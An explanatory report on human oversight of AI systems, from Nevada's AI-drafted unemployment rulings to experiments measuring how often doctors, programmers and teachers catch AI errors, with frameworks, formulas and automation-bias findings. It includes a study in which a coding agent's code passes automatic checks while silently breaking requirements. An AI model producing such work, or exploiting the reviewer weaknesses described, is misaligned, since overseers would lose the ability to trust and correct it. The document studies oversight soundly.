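# Human competence and bias in the oversight of AI systems

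## What does overseeing an AI system ask of a person?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor the system and can intervene to reduce its risks. Overseers include people who rate a chatbot's answers during its training, approve a system's actions before it takes them, review its decisions or audit it later. The practice rests on the assumptions that overseers can tell good output from bad and that they have reason to act when the output is bad. Lawmakers increasingly rely on both assumptions. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

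When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about their unemployment benefits, a state employee acting as a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation is paying for a Google-run tool to take over much of the reading and writing. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool goes through the hearing record, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes, which the referee must then sign off on. In March 2026 the department was testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. Some of the test rulings had relied on the wrong Nevada law, and at times the tool had not drawn on all of the appeal documents. The department's director, Christopher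 Sewell, said that both problems had been fixed. Six months earlier, in its entry for a technology award, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department had already claimed to have cut decision times by up to 75%.

The agency expects the referee's review to take 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool therefore saves no time on the easiest appeals, and on hard ones it saves time because the referee writes less and, presumably, reads less. The referee's job has changed from working out an answer to finding what is wrong with an existing one, with much less time to do it on hard appeals.

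### Where human judgement enters

Human judgement enters the life of this tool at four points, and the same four recur for most AI systems.

During training, people rate or correct outputs and developers use the results to adjust the system. The Nevada agency says that its referees' decisions and feedback will refine the tool. Chatbot developers do this on a far larger scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train one model to predict human ratings, then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the first model scores highly.

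People test an AI system before its release. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, and a success was a ruling that state workers judged correct. The rate therefore measures how often those workers agreed with the tool's rulings, and a wrong ruling counts as a success if they make the same mistake about a rule as the tool.

While the system is in use, the referee approves, edits or rejects each draft. Afterwards, auditors, appeal bodies and courts may examine what the system and its overseers did. Sewell cited a possible court case as one reason for wanting accurate rulings.

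Policy documents on oversight during use distinguish people "in the loop", who take part in every decision, from people "on the loop", who watch the system's overall operation and step in when something looks wrong. A Nevada referee who must sign every ruling is in the loop. The ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019 name both roles, along with "human-in-command", in which people also decide whether, when and how to use the system.

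These labels can hide gaps in oversight. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for staff to review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff are in the loop for every claim the model selects, but if it wrongly passes over a claim, no staff member reviews that claim as part of this process.

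### First-degree and second-degree oversight

Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at the University of Oxford, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. First-degree overseers can change the outcome of the initial decision, which Laux calls counterfactual influence. Examples include a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis and a Meta content moderator who decides whether a post stays up. Second-degree overseers review or correct an existing decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content on Facebook and Instagram, did this in 2022 when it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

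A developer who sets the fraud score above which a bank's software rejects a card payment affects the decision on every later payment without seeing any of them. Laux would decide case by case whether such developers should have oversight duties.

A person's degree of oversight also depends on the decision in question. The Nevada referee corrects an earlier decision about benefits but helps to make the appeal ruling, and so is a first-degree overseer of the AI that drafts the ruling. A judge who hears a later challenge to that ruling is a second-degree overseer. A district court in these cases cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's (Fordham IPLJ, 2024), so a mistake that the referee misses may be hard to undo.

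Some mistakes cannot be seen in a single ruling, such as the tool treating one group of claimants worse than another. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order retraining.

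Laux identifies two challenges that affect overseers of both degrees. They may lack competence because they have too little skill or training for the work, or because of cognitive bias. They may also face harmful incentives: too little time, a boring task, or a financial interest in approving what they see. The two challenges and two degrees form a two-by-two matrix.

| | Lack of competence | Harmful incentives |
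|---|---|---|
| **First-degree oversight** | A referee does not notice that the draft ruling relies on the wrong law. | A referee with a backlog signs draft rulings without checking them. |
| **Second-degree oversight** | A hospital's AI auditor lacks the statistical training to detect bias in treatment recommendations. | An auditor goes easy on a developer in the hope of another commission. |

Keeping the cells apart is useful because the people in them need different things. A doctor using a diagnostic tool must know both medicine and the tool. An auditor of the same tool could perhaps manage without a full medical education, but would need statistics. A busy referee needs more time, which wouldn't help an auditor who depends on the developer for work. Laux proposes six principles for designing institutions that account for these weaknesses.

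### Four conditions for effective oversight

The matrix has no cell for an overseer who is able and willing but not in a position to change anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cover this case in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and list four things a person needs to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On their account, each is necessary and the four together are sufficient.

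Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The Nevada referee formally has causal power, since no ruling goes out without the referee's signature. A referee would lose it in practice if managers routinely restored the AI's version after an edit or, more plausibly, if the schedule left no time to write a different ruling.

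Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The referee has better access than many overseers because they ran the hearing in person. But the tool could overlook a letter from the former employer, as it may have done during the early tests. The draft may still read well, and a referee who checks only the draft will not notice that the letter is missing.

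An overseer has self-control if they can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep takes away this ability, and tedium can too. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. Similarly, a referee who has read forty sound drafts in a row may look at the next one without taking it in.

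An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. The clearest failure is malice, as when a racist overseer of a university's admissions software overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. Conflicts between roles are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must correct unfairness in an AI's ranking of job candidates but must also invite only the best candidates to interview. A referee would face a similar conflict if the agency judged its referees by the number of appeals they closed.

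Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition and treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. A competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A referee who signs a ruling with no way of knowing that the tool skipped a document is therefore not morally responsible for the error, even if the agency's procedures assign responsibility to the referee. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people answer for harm they had no means to prevent.

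The illusion can extend to the public. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may well trust that hospital more, even if the doctors' approval improves nothing.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because the answer varies with the setting. The European Union's data protection supervisor takes a similar view in a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026), which calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and allows lighter forms where it is low. But this flexibility means that an agency can declare its referees' access to the facts sufficient without ever finding out how many bad drafts they catch. Gaube and colleagues address this problem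 by judging oversight by its results, so that it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

### Ignorance, bias and incentive

Suppose the tool drafts a ruling that denies someone benefits under a provision that does not apply, and the referee signs it. The referee may not have known the provision well enough to object. Or the referee may have known it well enough to reach the right answer from the file alone, but read the file with the draft's conclusion in mind and noticed mainly the evidence that supported it. Or the referee may have seen the mistake and signed anyway.

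A person overseeing an AI system can fail because they don't know enough, because their judgment is systematically biased, or because they have a reason not to intervene. These failures look the same from outside, since each ends with the person approving a wrong decision, but they need different remedies. Training or a fuller record helps someone who didn't know enough. It does much less for someone who had the full record and read it with a bias. For that case, Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the AI's output until the person has formed their own view.

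Neither remedy helps with the referee who recognised the error and let it through. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* reports that when the plan became public, Michele Evermore, a former official at the US Department of Labor, was concerned about this kind of pressure on reviewers who only have to tick a box while their office is trying to clear a backlog. Accountability can also discourage overrides. If overseers must file a report when they override the AI but not when they agree with it, Sterz and colleagues expect that some who doubt they could justify an override will let the output stand.

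The requirements for oversight overlap. Laux treats cognitive bias as a lack of competence and shortage of time as a matter of incentives, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure chiefly as a threat to epistemic access and causal power. Both views of time pressure can be right, because a hurried overseer learns less about the case and also has a reason to stop looking.

Two biases matter most for oversight. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. They add that after a long run without bad consequences, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, made a similar prediction about the appeals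 tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Researchers have found it in experts as well as lay people. Automation bias leads overseers to accept the AI's errors, but simply urging them to be more suspicious may lead them to replace its right answers with wrong ones instead.

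Which of the two is more likely seems to depend on the person and the task. In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among people with forecasting expertise, and when participants were choosing between the algorithm's advice and their own estimate. Laux infers that an untrained reviewer who has to settle a disagreement between an AI and a first-degree overseer might be especially inclined to side with the AI. This is a conjecture based on laboratory findings, and Laux calls for tests of particular systems in the settings where people use them.

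### Two origins of the worry

Engineers and psychologists were the first to doubt how well people monitor machines, in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic statement of the problem, describes how designers automate a task because they think people unreliable, then rely on those people to handle whatever the automation cannot. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, met the problem later, in training models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed scalable oversight among the field's open problems: how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, or cannot practically judge often. The owner of a cleaning robot could assess its work by inspecting the flat for hours, but nobody will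 do that after every clean, so the training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A mistake in training also has an added consequence, because a person who gives a bad answer a high rating helps make the model more likely to produce similar answers, whereas a plant operator who misses an alarm leaves the control system unchanged.

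## When does a human reviewer improve the result?

A reviewer who corrects some of an AI's mistakes will usually spoil some of its right answers too. Whether the output becomes more accurate overall depends on three numbers: the AI's error rate (e), the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, or catch rate (h), and the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects, or false override rate (f). Corrections add e × h to accuracy. Right outputs make up the other 1 − e of the total, and the reviewer spoils a fraction f of them. So:

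change in accuracy = e × h − (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5% corrects 40 of the wrong drafts but introduces errors into 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, but an agency that counted only the corrections would think the review was working.

A reviewer helps only if their overrides are right more often than wrong. They break even when h / f equals (1 − e) / e, which is 9 for this AI, and the invented reviewer's ratio is only 8. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows a judgement they share, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more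 than half the time.

They also analyse seven clinical studies in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. In one, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with an AI that was wrong 27% of the time. The published counts imply that the endoscopists corrected 42% of the AI's errors and overturned 5.5% of its right answers, which raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 80%. In another, radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI corrected about 66% of its errors but overturned 20% of its right answers, and accuracy fell from the AI's 80% to 77%.

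### Why a better AI is harder to check

The endoscopists' two rates were close to those of the invented reviewer, but they added seven points where the invented reviewer lost half a point, because their AI was wrong nearly three times as often. As an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. With an error rate of 2%, 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches 40% of them corrects eight. That reviewer breaks even by spoiling eight of the 980 right drafts, a false override rate of about 0.8%. At the original rate of 5%, the reviewer would spoil 49.

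Few people are likely to be that precise. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that assesses teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. Acting on every flag would have raised accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

The calculation holds the reviewer's two rates fixed, but they may change as errors become rarer. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. The students were not checking an AI's work, but a reviewer looking for a few bad drafts among many good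 ones has a similar task. People can also try less hard when they see a confident AI prediction, as *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment.

An organisation can partly avoid the problem by giving reviewers only the cases on which the AI is least confident, where its error rate is higher. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

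### What a missed error costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a missed error costs M and a wrong override costs W, the reviewer's average benefit per output is:

e × h × M − (1 − e) × f × W

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the first reviewer is well worth having, despite making the output slightly less accurate. Over 1,000 drafts, the reviewer's 40 corrections prevent 400 units of harm, while the 45 wrong overrides cause 45. This reviewer breaks even when a missed error does 12.5% more harm than a wrong override. With the AI that errs 2% of the time, a missed error must do about six times as much harm as a wrong override for the reviewer to break even.

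Review also takes the reviewer's time. At the ten-to-one ratio, the same reviewer reduces losses by 355 units per 1,000 outputs with the weaker AI but only 31 with the stronger one. Reviewing the stronger AI is therefore no longer worthwhile if the time spent checking one output is worth more than about 3% of the loss from a wrong override.

When overriding the AI means pausing, a missed error could plausibly do ten times as much harm as a wrong override. If an AI agent asks for permission to delete a database, a wrong refusal causes a delay, while a wrong approval may destroy the data. But a Nevada referee who rewrites a sound draft may issue a wrong ruling, which could do as much harm as a missed error. The ratio is then closer to one, and a reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 5% false override rate isn't good enough.

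### Spotting errors and acting on them

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by rejecting more outputs, but this also raises their false override rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they see. The theory also applies to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the reviewer should have caught.

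In the standard model, every output gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer intervenes whenever the impression exceeds a level called the criterion. Sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The invented reviewer's sensitivity is about 1.4. A reviewer with that sensitivity could have many different pairs of h and f, depending on the criterion.

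The best criterion for intervening depends on the error rate and the stakes. According to a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a reviewer should intervene when the evidence is at least a certain number of times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. In the notation used here, that number is (1 − e) / e × W / M. With an error rate of 10%, it is 9 if both mistakes are equally serious and 0.9 if a missed error is ten times as serious. The table applies the model to one reviewer, with the same sensitivity in every row.

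| How readily the reviewer intervenes | Catch rate | False override rate | Change in accuracy | Units saved per 1,000 outputs at ten-to-one costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely (best for accuracy) | 19% | 1.1% | +0.9 points | about 180 |
| As in the first example | 40% | 5% | −0.5 points | 355 |
| Often (best at ten-to-one costs) | 78% | 27% | −16 points | about 540 |

When the AI errs 2% of the time and missed errors are as bad as wrong corrections, this reviewer does best by leaving nearly everything alone. They would catch fewer than 2% of the errors and raise accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. So people who intervene less when errors are rare, as the students did with the blood cells, may be close to maximizing accuracy. Their caution does harm when missed errors have serious consequences.

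Training and incentives may change only how readily people intervene. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that, in decades of research on monitoring, decision aids have changed how readily human operators intervene without making them more sensitive. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When they raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells, and misses and false alarms became more balanced. An agency that penalised referees for missed errors might likewise move them down the table without making them better at finding errors.

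People also start with different criteria. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a negative view of AI corrected its labels more often than those with a favourable view. They wrongly changed more labels but were still more accurate overall, because they let fewer errors through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two people can be equally accurate even if one mostly misses errors and the other mostly raises false alarms. An organisation therefore has to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate to find out whether training has improved people's judgement.

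### Three standards of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person has to understand the situation well enough to take control safely, but doesn't need to find subtle mistakes in outputs that look normal. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In complementarity, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

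The radiologists who caught two thirds of the simulated AI's errors still fell short of complementarity, because they overturned too many of its right answers. Whether that matters depends partly on whether the hospital could use the AI alone. If the law forbids that, the hospital may reasonably ask whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it, and the radiologists did, by about one point. If the hospital could use the AI alone, it needs to know whether adding the doctors improves the result. When the stakes are high, a team that fails the complementarity test on accuracy may still pass if errors are weighted by the harm they cause.

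### People and AI together in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, drawn from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below) and 0.64 above people alone. AI usually helped people, but an organisation that knew which of the two was better would, on average, have done better to use that one by itself.

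Combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27) on decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an AI's output. They did better on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19), but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

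One of the experiments shows how much the person's own ability can matter. People received the same kind of help from equally accurate AIs on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so under the formula the whole difference comes from people's catch and false override rates. To add 17 points on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers will add least on the tasks where the AI most outperforms them.

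*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the losses might be fading. But the same researchers found losses again with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone but 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a separate AI auditor found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30.

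Health care seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these results may underrate what people can do with practice. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session and didn't tell them the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below in the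 other conditions, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap. If feedback is the cause, the pessimistic average may still apply to much real oversight, because many overseers rarely learn which of their approvals were mistaken. A Nevada referee, for example, may find out that a ruling was wrong only if someone challenges it.

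## How often do people catch an AI's mistakes?

To measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to give them outputs for which the researchers already know the right answers. Catch rates in these experiments have ranged from under 20% to 67%, depending on the people, the task and the kind of error. Some of the lowest rates were among professionals working in their own field.

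### Doctors and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI making mistakes. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and the on-screen trace also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

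Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's mistakes there. That is poor, since flipping a coin would have caught about 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

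Participants also lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was 90% accurate and participants were 81% accurate, so they must have rejected more than 9% of its right answers, even if they caught none of its errors.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, the remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss. In the last block, this group caught 52% of the AI's errors, while the other group caught 65%. The gap may be chance, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, but there was no sign of the expected benefit. The initial answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI's were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so these participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but they gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice.

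Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate. That is understandable when they were disagreeing with a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. However, the AI's reliability always declined in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad advice from those of time spent on the task.

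Clinicians did much better in a study of knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 scans twice, once with an AI and once without, two weeks apart. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong about 9% of the time, and that the clinicians caught 67% of its errors while overturning fewer than 1% of its right answers. The catch rate was roughly 100 times the false override rate, and a ratio of ten would have been enough for the errors they corrected to equal the ones they introduced. Clinicians using the AI were 96% accurate, compared with 91% for the AI alone and 87% for the clinicians alone, so the study showed complementarity.

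Even so, on the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 77% of the time without it but only 67% with it. In 132 cases, a clinician who had been right without the AI was wrong with it, and these cases made up almost half of the remaining errors. The harm was worst where the AI's output was uncertain, and in part of that range the clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. Yet none of the 20 clinicians interviewed accepted that the AI had misled them.

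The knee clinicians saw the AI's confidence next to each diagnosis, had studied examples of its mistakes, and had been warned not to rely on it completely. The heart-sound participants had only overall accuracy figures, which soon stopped being true. This difference in preparation may explain part of the gap between the catch rates, but neither study varied the preparation to find out.

### Programmers who thought the code was fine

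Someone checking a computer program has to work out what might be wrong and look for it, rather than simply compare the AI's answer with their own. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the last two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

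The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness doesn't explain these results. But much of that checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the correct balance is zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. In five of those they did not see what the evidence meant, and in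 four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition of automation bias that includes two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't detect it, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Programmers who relied on the passing checks made errors of omission, while doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis made errors of commission. A second opinion might help the doctors, but the programmers needed a better idea of what to test.

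The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because of that.

### Is it the machine or the advice?

People might follow an AI's bad advice even if they don't especially trust machines. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI or another person. They often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice from either source, and showed no general preference for or against the AI. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a tendency to go along with any second opinion.

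Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of attributing a mistake to an AI rather than a person. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI had. The mark was always either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (the work deserved 2). A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers didn't need to find the pupil's errors themselves.

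When a mark was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the right one with the AI label and 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the average error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

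The label affected teachers' marks less than the wrong mark itself did. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points out, and even the most accurate group was still out by nearly half that on average. Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to the AI's perceived ability. That is doubtful because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a mark.

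### Rejecting good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' finding that lay people favour algorithmic advice. But Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. They could also move their estimates partway towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and the person. If seeing errors explains the difference, the same overseer could trust an AI too much before its first obvious mistake and too little afterwards.

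Specialists can also be slow to accept good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about 21% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements suggests milder disease, and persisted after the AI had indicated the correct diagnosis. Five cardiologists are too few to show how common this problem is, and some may have disagreed with the experts whose diagnoses served as the answer key.

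### Does expertise protect people?

Three experiments allow a comparison of catch rates by experience. In the coding study, participants rated their own skill. In the second, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the third, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes reported bulges that weren't there. The brain-scan figures are the shares of these false findings that readers still rated as unremarkable.

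| Catch rate | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Brain scans | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Python code | 17% | 39% | 57% |

Catch rates rose with experience in all three, but even the most experienced groups missed more than a third of the errors. The most experienced radiologists caught far more errors than the least experienced, and the mammogram figures suggest they didn't do so simply by ignoring more advice, good and bad. When the AI's suggestion was right, they rated 82% of mammograms correctly, compared with 80% for the least experienced. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the least experienced radiologists would have made the AI's output about eight percentage points less accurate, and the most experienced about one point more accurate.

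The brain-scan study separates skill at reading scans from resistance to bad advice. Without the AI, all three groups rated 60% to 63% of the relevant scans as unremarkable. With it, the figure fell from 63% to 23% for the inexperienced readers and stayed the same for the most experienced. This is consistent with expertise protecting readers from bad advice, but each group had only three readers.

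In other experiments, expertise gave less protection. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, and in the knee experiment the AI misled clinicians at every level of experience. Expertise can also make people overrule good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* notes that several studies have found that non-experts prefer algorithmic decisions but experts do not. In Logg's experiments, professional forecasters' reluctance to follow algorithmic advice made them less accurate than lay people.

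*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that less experienced people have more to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. In the knee study, the AI raised the accuracy of clinicians without specialist training from 79% to 95.5%, while specialists went from 96.5% to 98.2%. A hospital could reasonably give such an AI to its junior doctors to help with diagnosis, but it would be a mistake to count on those doctors to catch the AI's errors.

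People who know about AI still need to know the task to catch its mistakes. In the coding study, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no better than others at fixing silent defects. Among the Greek teachers, those most confident with technology showed the extra deference to harsh AI marks, though the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in AI, including how to spot its errors, but were still swayed by mistakes planted in ChatGPT's suggestions.

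### Prejudiced overseers

An attentive, skilled overseer can still approve an unfair decision because they share the prejudice behind it, or reject a fair recommendation because it goes against their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both problems in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and banking professionals chose whom to lend to.

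The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

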